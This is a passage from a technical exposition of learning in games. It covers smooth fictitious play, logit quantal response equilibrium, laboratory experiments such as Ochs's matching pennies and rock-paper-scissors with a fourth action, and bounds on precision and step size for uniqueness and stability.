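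One circuit of the triangle takes 2.89 units of clock time. If all rounds count equally, the number of rounds grows 18-fold with each circuit, so the latest circuit always contains most of the rounds played so far and average play never settles. With a constant step size, every circuit takes about the same number of rounds, 289 at η = 0.01. Average play then converges to the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), here about (0.29, 0.34, 0.37), even though beliefs continue to cycle. Benaïm and colleagues proved that average play under smooth responses approaches the TASP as both the noise and the step size go to zero.

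The TASP is so close to the Nash equilibrium that someone who looked only at average frequencies could easily conclude that the population had reached equilibrium. Average payoffs distinguish the two more clearly, since they are zero on the cycle and −0.53 at the Nash equilibrium. Payoffs are also higher on the cycle in Shapley's game. If two players with discounted beliefs follow Shapley's cycle, each uses every action a third of the time, as in equilibrium. But exactly one of them earns 1 in every round, so their payoffs sum to 1 instead of the 2/3 they would get on average by mixing independently.

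In other games, the cycle can be detected from average play. Benaïm and colleagues add a fourth action to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win gives 1 and a loss gives −3. The fourth action yields −0.1 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while the others yield 0.1 against it. The Nash equilibrium uses the fourth action 85% of the time and the other three 5% each. Yet from almost every starting point, the exact best-response dynamics move away from this equilibrium, the fourth action stops being a best response, and its share tends to zero. The TASP is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), so equilibrium and learning predict very different average play, and an experiment can compare the two predictions.

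## Laboratory tests of logit equilibrium and of its stability

If people learn as smooth fictitious play describes, their average choices should lie near a logit equilibrium, and they should settle there only if that equilibrium is stable. Economists have tested both predictions in the laboratory since the 1990s. People depart from Nash equilibrium in roughly the direction that logit equilibrium predicts, but the estimated precision varies from game to game. Cycles are larger in games with an unstable equilibrium, although they also persist in games where, in theory, they should die out.

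### Ochs's matching pennies

In one version of Ochs's 1995 experiment with unequal matching pennies, player 1's large payoff was 4, so the Nash equilibrium is (0.5, 0.2). McKelvey and Palfrey converted all payoffs to 1982 US cents and found the precision β at which the logit equilibrium makes Ochs's data most probable. Turocy (2016) repeated the calculation with Gambit in *Doing statistical game theory* and got the same estimates.

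| Rounds | Observed (x, y) | Estimated β | Logit equilibrium at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | (0.527, 0.366) | 1.85 | (0.616, 0.383) |
| 17–32 | (0.573, 0.393) | 1.57 | (0.610, 0.405) |
| 33–48 | (0.610, 0.302) | 3.31 | (0.614, 0.301) |
| 49–52 | (0.455, 0.285) | unlimited | (0.500, 0.200) |

Both frequencies stayed above their Nash values for 48 rounds, as logit predicts, and the fit was within 0.004 in rounds 33–48. In the first block, however, player 1 used the first action much less often than the fitted equilibrium implies.

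The last row does not show convergence to Nash equilibrium, because both players favoured their worse action, which no positive precision can explain. Against y = 0.285, player 1's first action pays 0.12 cents more than the second, yet player 1 chose it less than half the time. Player 2's first action pays 0.10 cents more against x = 0.455, yet player 2 chose it only 28.5% of the time. A second method, which estimates β from the observed frequencies and payoffs without solving for an equilibrium, gives β = 0 for these four rounds. The first method fits a point on the curve of logit equilibria. Points on the curve with y near 0.285 have x near 0.61, so the best compromise is the end of the curve, at the Nash equilibrium.

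Estimates of β from small samples are noisy. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 rounds each, with players who followed the logit equilibrium at β = 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2. The original paper reports a log-likelihood of −1,747 for the first block, but Turocy gets −2,796. He assumed 2,048 choices by each player. With 1,280 choices the log-likelihood would be −1,748, so the sample was probably smaller than he assumed. This doesn't affect the estimates of β, because they depend only on the frequencies.

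Precision also differs between experiments. McKelvey and Palfrey estimate it at about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, a zero-sum game with four actions per player, and about 0.25 for Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's 1992 experiment, a zero-sum game with five actions per player. Both estimates are in the same units as those for Ochs's game.

Gambit's fits consider only the principal branch, which could mislead in games with several logit equilibria. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a method that can estimate the logit model even when there are multiple equilibria, and demonstrates it on an asymmetric game of chicken. The paper does not test the model.

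### Changing the size of the payoffs

Larger payoffs act like a higher β, so the logit model predicts that people respond to payoffs more precisely when the stakes are higher. When player 1's large payoff is 9, the logit equilibrium at β = 0.5 is (0.831, 0.418). Quadrupling both players' payoffs should move play to (0.861, 0.191), while the Nash equilibrium stays at (0.5, 0.1). McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, 2000) tested such predictions in two-action games with a unique mixed equilibrium and found little support for them. A version of the model that lets precision differ between players fitted significantly better.

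*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) reports mixed results from other attempts to use one noise distribution across games. Monica Capra and colleagues used a single distribution to explain how claims in the traveler's dilemma change between treatments. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong found that a single distribution predicts poorly across a wider set of games, and suggested that the noise depends on the scale of the payoffs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey could fit the data from an asymmetric matching pennies game only after allowing for risk aversion.

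Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published a larger comparison in 2008, using 12 two-action games whose only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Each of 108 groups played one game for 200 rounds, with four people in each role and randomly changing opponents. They compared Nash and logit equilibrium with three other concepts. In action-sampling equilibrium, players best-respond to a small sample of their opponents' choices. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players try each action a few times and keep the one that earned more. In impulse balance equilibrium, players feel a pull towards whichever action would have paid more, and losses count double. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first and logit fourth, ahead only of Nash.

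Christoph Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed these data in 2011 and corrected errors in the calculations. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the other four concepts now fitted about equally well. In data from earlier experiments, they also found that the other concepts outperformed impulse balance once those concepts too included loss aversion. The data from the 864 participants are thus strong evidence against Nash equilibrium, but little evidence for logit over rivals that describe quite different ways of choosing.

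### Can any data refute the model?

Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game if the payoff shocks can follow any distribution. For any finite game and any choice frequencies in which each action has a positive share, some shocks with mean zero make these frequencies an exact quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the shocks to different actions must be independent, and also if they must all have the same distribution but may be correlated.

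The proof constructs shocks for one player at a time, holding the opponent's observed frequencies fixed so that each action has a known expected payoff. In the last four rounds of Ochs's game, for example, player 1 chose the second action 54.5% of the time although its expected payoff was 0.12 lower. Suppose this action carries a shock of +0.2 with probability 0.545 and −0.24 otherwise, which averages zero, and the first action carries none. Player 1 then prefers the second action exactly when its shock is positive, which is 54.5% of the time. For player 2, a shock to the second action of +0.2 with probability 0.715 and −0.50 otherwise reproduces the observed frequencies in the same way. With these shocks, the observed play is an exact equilibrium, although no positive logit precision fits it.

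If all shocks must have the same distribution, correlation between them can still produce any choice probability. Let the shock to the better of two actions be uniform between −κ and κ, and let the shock to the worse action equal that shock plus δ, wrapping around to −κ when the sum exceeds κ. Both shocks are then uniform between −κ and κ. If δ exceeds the payoff gap, the player chooses the worse action unless the sum exceeds κ, so the probability of choosing it is 1 − δ/(2κ). A suitable κ gives any value between 0 and 1.

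A good fit is therefore informative only to the extent that the assumptions about the noise rule out some outcomes. Logit usually rules out a great deal, because its equilibria form curves along which only β varies. In Ochs's game, the curve never takes x above 0.62. But Haile and colleagues also point to a game with three actions each, among those that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted, in which logit can fit a wide range of outcomes. Above a low threshold of β, player 1 almost never uses the second action, and almost any division between the first and third actions fits some β, provided the third is at least as common as the first.

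Goeree and colleagues replied to an early version of this argument in 2005 with *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, which restricts the responses directly instead of the shocks. Responses must satisfy four conditions:

- Every action has positive probability.
- Probabilities change continuously with expected payoffs.
- Raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
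- Actions with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities.

In Ochs's game with a large payoff of 4, the last condition requires x above 0.5 and y between 0.2 and 0.5, which covers 15% of possible pairs. All three blocks of 16 rounds pass this test, but the final four rounds fail it. The region is much larger than the logit curve, so passing is weaker evidence, but failing would count against every model of this kind, not just the logit formula.

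Haile and colleagues also suggest comparing behaviour across games. If the distribution of shocks stays the same when payoffs change, choices must shift towards the actions that gained. If an experimenter removes one of a player's actions, no remaining action can become less likely, provided that the expected payoffs of the remaining actions have not changed. Normally the opponent's reaction would change them. They avoid this by using games in which the opponent sees the player's choice before moving, so that the reply to each action stays the same.

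Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the first of these ideas into a formal test that doesn't assume logit. Let u list a player's expected payoffs from each action in one game, and π the probabilities with which the player chooses them. Let u′ and π′ be the same for a second game. Then

(u′ − u)·(π′ − π) ≥ 0

must hold for any distribution of shocks that is the same in both games. Similar inequalities apply to cycles of three or more games.

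In the experiment, 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, played two or four card-matching games with three actions each, for 10 or 20 rounds per game. The games differed only in the row player's payoffs, and every student played both roles. On the pooled data, the test rejected the model, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from row players.

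In the fourth game, the published frequencies imply that the row player's second action earned 19.7 on average against the column players' actual choices, while the other two earned 17.8 and 17.3. Yet row players chose the second action only 22% of the time and the first 47%. This game differs from the basic version only in that one outcome of the first action has a higher payoff. Row players seem to have chosen the first action for that payoff without allowing for the column players' response to it.

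Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, which allows each person to have different noise, as McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's version does. They could reject the model at the 5% level for only 29 of the 96 students. This result is weak support for the model, because each student made few choices per game and the average student still violated about 42% of the inequalities. The individual tests also examine only whether a person responds sensibly to some belief about opponents, not whether the two sides are in equilibrium.

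### Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action

These experiments provide little evidence about whether stability matters, because the logit equilibrium is always stable in games like matching pennies. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) therefore used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, called Dumb.

In the unstable game, a win pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable game, a win pays 150, a tie 60 and a loss 0. In both games, Dumb pays 90 against any of the other three actions and 0 against itself, and the other actions pay 20 against Dumb. Both games have the same Nash equilibrium, which uses Dumb half the time. They also have the same logit equilibrium at any given β, and Dumb's share in it rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as β increases. The games differ in stability, as the logit equilibrium of the unstable game loses its stability at β ≈ 0.17. In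 that game, the TASP, which is the time average of the cycle under exact best responses, does not use Dumb.

The experiment had 144 subjects in groups of 12. In each of 80 rounds, each subject played against a random member of their group and stated their beliefs about that person's choice. 100 points were worth $5 in half of the sessions and $2 in the other half. Higher pay should raise the share of Dumb choices if people are at the logit equilibrium, and lower it if the equilibrium is unstable and they are cycling.

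| Game and pay | Share of Dumb over all rounds | Estimated long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high pay | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Unstable, low pay | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Stable, high pay | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Stable, low pay | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Higher pay lowered Dumb's share in the unstable game, as learning theory predicts and logit equilibrium does not. Dumb's share also differed significantly between the two games when pay was high (p = 0.035), but not when it was low (p = 0.165). Yet the share never came close to zero, and it tended to rise over time even in the unstable game. Stated beliefs give some further evidence of instability. They changed 20% to 27% less from round to round in the second half of the session than in the first in three treatments, but only 2% less in the unstable game with high pay.

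The estimated precision is hard to reconcile with this account. Cason and colleagues fitted several learning models, and their estimates of the precision β range from 0.01 to 0.07. At such low precision the equilibrium is stable in both games, so the theory predicts no difference between them. These estimates also don't explain the Dumb share of 0.42 in the stable game, which would require a β of about 0.24 at the logit equilibrium. The fits also suggest that people learned almost entirely from the payoffs they received rather than from what other actions would have earned, whereas players in fictitious play use both. The experiment thus supports the predicted direction of the effects, but not their size or the mechanism.

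### Cycles in continuous time

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) reports a second experiment, which found much clearer cycles. Each person played against the average strategy of a group of eight, and a coloured triangle on the screen showed the current payoff of every possible mixture. All three games have the Nash equilibrium (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which pays 48.

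In these games, the trace of Q₁A at the Nash equilibrium equals the payoff from a tie minus the equilibrium payoff. It is 60 − 48 = 12 in the two unstable games and 36 − 48 = −12 in the stable one. The stable game is therefore stable at every β, while the unstable games lose stability at a β of about 0.18. The second unstable game reverses the order in which the actions beat one another, so its cycles should run in the opposite direction.

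Eleven groups played 25 periods of three minutes each. Some periods ran in continuous time, in which a player's strategy either jumped to its new target at once or took 10 seconds to move from one corner of the triangle to another. Others consisted of 20 rounds of 9 seconds, in which players chose either any mixture or only a pure action. The rotation index below is based on how often a group's average strategy crossed a line from the Nash equilibrium to the edge of the triangle, and is 1 if every crossing was counterclockwise and −1 if every crossing was clockwise. The distance is the root mean square distance of the group's average strategy from the Nash equilibrium.

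| How players adjusted | Rotation index, stable game | Rotation index, first unstable game | Distance, stable game | Distance, first unstable game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Rounds, any mixture | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Rounds, pure actions | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In every treatment, play in the first unstable game rotated in the predicted direction and was significantly further from equilibrium than in the stable game. In the second unstable game, which groups played only with slow adjustment, the index was −0.94, so the cycles did reverse. All the distances from equilibrium are smaller than the 0.43 of the cycle under exact best responses, as expected if people respond with some noise.

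Chance explains part of the distance from equilibrium. If eight people independently chose pure actions with the equilibrium probabilities, their average would typically lie 0.28 from equilibrium, nearly as far as the 0.30 observed in the stable game. Such sampling error helps explain why earlier experiments, in which people chose pure actions in rounds, found weak cycles or none. Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy (2012) had 30 groups of eight play rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds and also found distances close to those expected from sampling error, except in their most unstable game.

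Average play fitted the TASP better than the Nash equilibrium in the unstable games. With slow adjustment, the groups used rock 23% and paper 28% of the time in the first unstable game, and 30% and 24% in the second. The TASP predicts this reversal (24% and 31%, then 31% and 24%), while Nash equilibrium predicts 25% for both actions in both games. Average payoffs were also higher in the unstable games, at 48.8 to 50.7 points, than in the stable game, at 47.6 to 48.0. The TASP predicts 51.1 for the unstable games. However, the differences are small, and a statistical test rejected the Nash frequencies in every treatment, including those with the stable game.

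The main surprise was that play cycled in the stable game. With continuous adjustment, the cycles usually shrank from the first period of a block to the last, but play remained about 0.1 away from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that players moved too far at once. Large steps can make an equilibrium unstable even if it is stable under the differential equation, and the eigenvalues of Q₁A roughly indicate how large the steps must be. At β = 0.2, play converges to the stable game's equilibrium only if the group closes less than about 30% of the gap to its logit response in each round. At β = 0.5, the limit is about 10%.

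The experiment did not measure step size directly, but the authors expected it to be smallest with slow continuous adjustment, larger with instant adjustment, larger again in rounds with mixtures, and largest in rounds with pure actions. The distances in the stable game increase in this order. The distances in the first unstable game do too, except that instant adjustment produced larger cycles than rounds with mixtures.

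## Bounds on precision and step size for games of any size, 2010 to 2026

When each player has two actions, the logit equilibrium is unique if β is below 4/√(ac), a bound that depends only on the payoffs. Such a guarantee is more useful in larger games, where response curves cannot be drawn and a computer search can miss an equilibrium. One way to prove uniqueness is to show that logit responses bring any two pairs of strategies closer together. Another is to show that the entropy terms of the modified game outweigh any interests the players share. Even when the equilibrium is unique, players who adjust too fast can overshoot it, as the groups in Cason and colleagues' stable game seem to have done.

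### How strongly a logit response can react

If player 1's expected payoffs change by a small vector d, the logit response p changes by β(Diag(p) − pp′)d. The length of this change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most β/2 times the length of d. Because the matrix Diag(p) − pp′ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, it is enough to show that d·(Diag(p) − pp′)d is at most 1/2 when d has length 1. This expression is the variance of the entries of d with weights p. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared gap between the largest and smallest values, and that squared gap is at most 2 for a vector of length 1. The response reaches the bound when two actions have probability 1/2 each and one gains what the other loses. In that case, with β = 1, a payoff change of (0.1, −0.1) moves the probabilities by about (0.05, −0.05).

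Only part of the payoff matrix A affects player 1's response to a change in player 2's strategy. Player 2's probabilities always sum to 1, so the entries of a change v in them sum to zero, and adding a constant to all of player 1's payoffs doesn't change the logit response. Subtracting the row average and the column average from each entry of A, then adding back the average of the whole matrix, removes the parts that have no effect. The norm of the resulting matrix, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. In a two-action game in which player 1's gain from the first action is ay + b, ‖A‖ is |a|/2, which is 2 for matching pennies and 1 for the coordination game. Shapley's matrix only rearranges the entries of v, so its norm is also 1.

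### Uniqueness by contraction

Tongxi Wang proved a theorem for any number of interacting populations which, for two players, guarantees a unique logit equilibrium if q = β max(‖A‖, ‖B‖)/2 is below 1. A change in player 2's strategy moves player 1's logit response by at most β‖A‖/2 times the length of the change, and a change in player 1's strategy moves player 2's response by at most β‖B‖/2 times its length. So if both players replace their strategies with their logit responses, the distance between any two pairs of strategies shrinks to at most q times what it was. Equilibria do not move under this replacement, so the distance between two different equilibria could not shrink, and there is therefore only one.

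Contraction also guarantees that play converges to the equilibrium. Under full replacement, each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most q, from any start. Under the smooth best-response dynamics, the distance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(1 − q)s) in clock time s. In the coordination game at β = 1, q is 1/2, so ten rounds of full replacement cut the distance at least 1,024-fold. A program can bound its error without knowing the equilibrium, because the distance before a round is at most the length of that round's move divided by 1 − q.

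Older proofs bounded the change in the logit response by β times the length of the payoff change, rather than β/2 times, and so needed β times the norm to be below 1. They also used the norm of the whole payoff matrix, including the parts that have no effect on choices. If player 1 in the coordination game receives an extra 100 whenever player 2 chooses the first action, the logit responses stay the same, but the norm of the unadjusted matrix rises from 1 to about 142. The older condition then guarantees uniqueness only up to β = 0.007, while Wang's still guarantees it up to β = 2.

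No constant above 2 guarantees uniqueness in every game, because the coordination game has more than one equilibrium as soon as β exceeds 2. In some games, the equilibrium can stay unique well above the bound. For example, when two players try to match on one of three actions, the bound is again 2, but the equilibrium stays unique until β is about 2.75.

The bound improves if the two players have very different stakes. Two rounds of full replacement turn x into p(q(x)), and this map multiplies distances by at most β²‖A‖‖B‖/4. The guarantee therefore holds if β√(‖A‖‖B‖) is below 2. Unequal matching pennies has norms of 5 and 1, so the guarantee extends from β = 0.4 to 0.89. If player 1's choice does not affect the payoff differences between player 2's actions, ‖B‖ is zero and the equilibrium is unique at every β.

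### Uniqueness when entropy outweighs common interest

The contraction argument uses the size of the players' reactions but not their direction. In matching pennies, these reactions oppose each other, so the equilibrium is unique at every precision β, although the contraction bound guarantees uniqueness only up to β = 1.

Melo (2022), in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria*, used variational inequalities, which can take into account the direction in which the slopes of payoffs change. For logit, the inequality requires that no small change in either player's strategy raises that player's payoff in the modified game, where payoffs include entropy terms. The solution is unique if the modified game is strictly monotone, meaning that for any move from one pair of strategies to another, the slopes of the players' modified payoffs change, on balance, against the move. The entropy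 terms always work against the move, but the players' original payoffs can work for it if the players share interests.

The following calculation for two players, including its constant of 4, is this text's own. It combines the idea of monotonicity with a fact about entropy that Wang proved. Suppose that (x, y) and (x*, y*) are both logit equilibria, and let u = x − x* and v = y − y*. At an equilibrium, ln xᵢ equals β(Ay)ᵢ plus a constant. Subtracting the same equation for x*, multiplying by uᵢ and adding over player 1's actions removes the constants, because the entries of u sum to zero:

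Σ uᵢ(ln xᵢ − ln xᵢ*) = β u·Av.

The corresponding equation for player 2 has β v·Bu on the right. Together, the two right-hand sides come to β u·(A + B′)v.

The left-hand side of player 1's equation is the average of Σ uᵢ²/zᵢ over the points z on the straight line from x* to x. Let m be the total probability that u moves between actions, and let s be the combined probability, at z, of the actions that gain. The sum is then at least m²/s + m²/(1 − s), which is at least 4m². Since the squared length of u is at most 2m², the sum is at least twice that squared length. With |u| and |v| for the lengths, the two equations therefore imply

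2|u|² + 2|v|² ≤ β‖A + B′‖ |u||v|.

The left side is at least 4|u||v|. If β‖A + B′‖ is below 4, the inequality can hold only if u and v are both zero, so there is a single logit equilibrium.

Each entry of A + B′ is the sum of the two players' payoffs in that cell. In matching pennies the matrix is zero, so the condition holds at every β. In the coordination game its norm is 2, which gives the exact threshold of β = 2. In Shapley's game exactly one player wins in six of the nine cells and nobody wins in the other three. The norm is 1, so the condition guarantees uniqueness below β = 4, twice the contraction bound. The condition holds whenever the contraction condition does, because ‖A + B′‖ is never more than ‖A‖ + ‖B‖.

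Like the zero-sum theorems, the condition covers more cases if it allows one player's payoffs to be rescaled. In unequal matching pennies, ‖A + B′‖ is 4, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for β below 1. Multiplying player 2's equation by a positive weight k before adding changes the condition to β‖A + kB′‖ < 4√k, which needs to hold for only one k. In unequal matching pennies, the norm is zero at k = 5, so uniqueness is guaranteed for every β. For two-action games in which ac is positive, the best choice of k gives the earlier bound of 4/√(ac).

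Applying the same inequality to the Jacobian shows that the real part of each eigenvalue ν of QH is at most ‖A + B′‖/4. When β is below the bound, this real part is less than 1/β, so the unique equilibrium is also locally stable under smooth learning. But the condition doesn't guarantee convergence when players fully replace their strategies in each round.

### The largest step that works

If both players close only a fraction η of the gap to their logit responses in every round, each eigenvalue μ of the full-replacement map becomes 1 − η + ημ. For μ = g + hi, the new eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 exactly when

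η < 2(1 − g)/((1 − g)² + h²).

Learning is stable for small enough steps if g is below 1 and unstable for every step size if g is above 1, so the condition on g is the same as for smooth learning. These calculations assume that mixed strategies adjust directly, as they would in a large population, without the fluctuations that single random actions add.

In matching pennies with precision β, μ = ±iβ, so the equilibrium is stable when the step size η is below 2/(1 + β²). Full replacement (η = 1) is therefore stable only when β < 1, which is also the contraction bound. Convergence is fastest at half the limit, η = 1/(1 + β²), where each round multiplies a deviation by β/√(1 + β²).

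| β | Step size must be below | Fastest step size | Rounds to cut a deviation to a tenth at the fastest step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 118 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.0099 | 463 |

Players whose step size exceeds the limit end up in a cycle. At β = 2, full replacement produces a four-round cycle in which each player chooses one action 98% of the time for two rounds and then the other for two rounds. Players who best-respond to each other's latest move cycle in almost the same way. Smooth fictitious play avoids this cycle because its step size in round t is 1/t, which falls below the limit after about β²/2 rounds, or about 50 rounds at β = 10.

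A similar limit applies to zero-sum games of any size. The eigenvalues are purely imaginary, with absolute values of at most β‖A‖/2, so the equilibrium is locally stable for any step size below 2/(1 + β²‖A‖²/4). Having more actions therefore does not by itself require smaller steps.

In Shapley's game, the eigenvalues of the full-replacement map all have absolute value β/3. The equilibrium is thus locally stable under full replacement only when β is below 3, although smooth learning is stable up to β = 6. Between these two values, the step size must be below

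(18 − 3β)/(9 − 3β + β²),

which is 0.46 at β = 4 and 0.16 at β = 5, and reaches zero at β = 6. Above 6, smaller steps only slow the escape from equilibrium.

In the coordination game, the eigenvalues at (0.5, 0.5) are ±β/2. This equilibrium is stable for any step size η up to 1 when β is below 2, and for no step size when β is above 2. Above 2, the two outer equilibria are stable even at η = 1, but players may not reach them. At β = 3 and η = 1, players who start at (0.9, 0.1) end up alternating between about (0.929, 0.071) and (0.071, 0.929), and choose matching actions in only 13% of rounds. This cycle is stable under small disturbances. It exists only if η is above 4/(2 + β), or 0.8 at β = 3, so it disappears if players change their strategies a little more slowly.

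### Uniform stability and the cost of precision

In matching pennies, the step-size limit falls roughly like 1/β². In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) prove a similar bound for a whole class of mixed equilibria. In every round, their players close a fixed fraction of the gap to a smoothed best response, which need not be logit. The learning is uncoupled, meaning that no player's rule depends on the other players' payoffs. Because Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule of a broad class converges stably to Nash equilibrium in every game, So and Ma ask which mixed equilibria such players can learn.

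Their answer depends on a property they call uniform stability. A fully mixed Nash equilibrium is uniformly stable if all the eigenvalues of QH are purely imaginary or zero for every permissible Q, and therefore for every form of smoothing. Hofbauer and Hopkins's converse theorem uses the same condition, and with two players only rescaled zero-sum games satisfy it. So and Ma allow any number of players. With three or more, the matrix H changes with the strategies, so their convergence theorem requires the condition to hold throughout a region around the equilibrium.

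Uniform stability also has an economic meaning. At a fully mixed equilibrium, all of player 1's actions earn the same, so if the players jointly move by u and v, the part of player 1's payoff that depends on player 1's own choice changes by u·Av. The same part of player 2's payoff changes by v·Bu. Hofbauer and Hopkins's proof shows that if some joint move makes both changes positive, some smoothing makes the equilibrium unstable. At a uniformly stable equilibrium, therefore, no joint move can benefit both players in this sense. So and Ma call this property strategic Pareto optimality and prove it for any number of players, at least for joint moves near the equilibrium. Their proof restricts each player to the straight line between the equilibrium strategy and an alternative, so that one number describes each strategy, and shows that at least one player does not gain.

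The result contrasts with the prisoner's dilemma, where learning players settle on mutual defection. But strategic Pareto optimality ignores any part of a player's payoff that the player's own action does not affect. If each player in matching pennies gets a bonus of 10 whenever the opponent chooses the first action, the best responses stay the same, and so does the uniformly stable equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5), where each player earns 5 on average. Both players would earn more, 11 and 9, if they always chose the first action, even though the equilibrium is "collectively rational" in So and Ma's sense.

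In terms of precision, So and Ma's step-size bound is

η ≤ 1/(2(1 + β²W²)),

where W bounds the absolute values of the eigenvalues of QH. In matching pennies W is 1, and the bound is a quarter of the exact limit. If a game has a unique Nash equilibrium and it is uniformly stable throughout a region around it, players who start close enough to the smoothed equilibrium approach it at least as fast as exp(−ηt/2) over t rounds, up to a constant factor. The number of rounds therefore grows like β², apart from logarithms. The players' losses relative to exact best responses shrink like 1/β. With T rounds available, players can afford a β of about √T, so their losses shrink roughly like T to the power −1/2.

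In unequal matching pennies, a higher β reduces player 2's loss from not best-responding but slows convergence. At β = 10, player 2 loses 0.022 per round at the logit equilibrium, and a deviation takes about 210 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size at the fastest step size. At β = 100, the loss is only 0.0022, but the same reduction takes about 21,000 rounds.

The theorem guarantees convergence only if the players start close enough to the equilibrium, and how close depends on β. Because So and Ma give no formula for this distance, their rate does not cover players who adopt a high precision while still far from the equilibrium. The theorem also covers equilibria that leave some actions unused, if those actions are strictly worse than the ones played against the opponents' equilibrium strategies. At high precision, players choose the unused actions so rarely that only the remaining actions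 affect stability.

So and Ma prove that if an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, there is at least one form of smoothing for which the smoothed equilibria near it are unstable at every step size once the noise is low enough. This does not rule out convergence under logit. So and Ma believe that the result should hold for almost all smoothings, but the three-action game used to compare logit with strong tastes is a counterexample. In that game, the two eigenvalues of Q₁AQ₂B are different, real and negative under logit, so they stay real and negative for every smoothing sufficiently close to logit. All of these smoothings therefore keep the equilibrium stable, although the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game.

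### Can players learn to be precise?

The calculations so far treat β as given. McKelvey and Palfrey had suggested that players become more precise with experience, but Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, points out that experience improves payoff estimates only if the opponent's behaviour is reasonably steady. In his model, players start at β = 0 and repeatedly replace their strategies with logit responses. Each time play converges to a locally stable equilibrium, their precision rises slightly, and the process repeats until play fails to converge. Compte calls the last precision at which play converged the limit precision, and the model's prediction is the stable equilibrium at that precision.

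If the logit equilibrium is unique at every β, the limit precision is essentially the β at which some eigenvalue of the full-replacement map first reaches absolute value 1. It is 1 in matching pennies and 3 in Shapley's game. The predicted play in both games is still the Nash equilibrium, because equal probabilities are a logit equilibrium at every β. In unequal matching pennies the limit precision is about 1.66, where the logit equilibrium is about (0.88, 0.22), far from the Nash equilibrium of (0.5, 0.1). Compte shows that the limit precision is generally finite in games without a pure equilibrium, because mixed equilibria become unstable under full replacement when β is high.

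The prediction has no free parameter, and it does not change if all payoffs are multiplied by the same number, because β adjusts in inverse proportion. As Compte notes, this fits McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's finding that larger payoffs did not change behaviour in the way a fixed β predicts. The rule also does fairly well in Ochs's experiment with a large payoff of 4. With the payoffs in cents that McKelvey and Palfrey used, the rule stops at β ≈ 2.5 and predicts play of about (0.62, 0.34). The observed frequencies averaged about (0.57, 0.35) over the first 48 rounds. This mainly tests the prediction for y, because x lies between 0.5 and 0.62 at every precision.

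Some games have what Compte calls thick barriers, where play is stable at low and high precision but unstable in between. In one of his examples, each player has four actions. The first three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, and the fourth earns 1 against itself and 2 against the third. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose the fourth action. This equilibrium is strict because the first action earns θ < 1 against the fourth.

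| θ | Limit precision | Stable again above | Probability of the fourth action at the limit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | none | none needed | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 3.24 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 2.62 | 7.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 29 | 0.30 |

At θ = 0.9, players whose precision rises gradually from zero would have to pass through a range of precisions in which their behaviour keeps cycling. Players with a precision of β = 30 could stay at the pure equilibrium, but the process never reaches it.

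Compte finds an even wider range of β in which play fails to converge in a version of the centipede game. Two players each choose a date from 1 to 100 at which to stop, and whoever stops first gets 70% of a pie that grows by one unit per date. Each player wants to stop just before the other, which should push both towards the earliest dates. But play stops converging once β exceeds 0.3, when the most common stopping date is 42, and it cycles until β reaches about 30. People in experiments also tend to wait much longer than Nash equilibrium predicts.

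The limit on precision depends on the step size η, and Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise it. In matching pennies, the limit is √(2/η − 1), which is 1 for full replacement (η = 1), 4.4 at η = 0.1 and 14 at η = 0.01. If the step size keeps shrinking, as in smooth fictitious play, there is no limit. In Shapley's game, the limit stays at or below 6 however slowly the players adjust. Under Compte's rule, both games count as hard to learn, although slower adjustment would help only in matching pennies.

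### Learning from one's own payoffs

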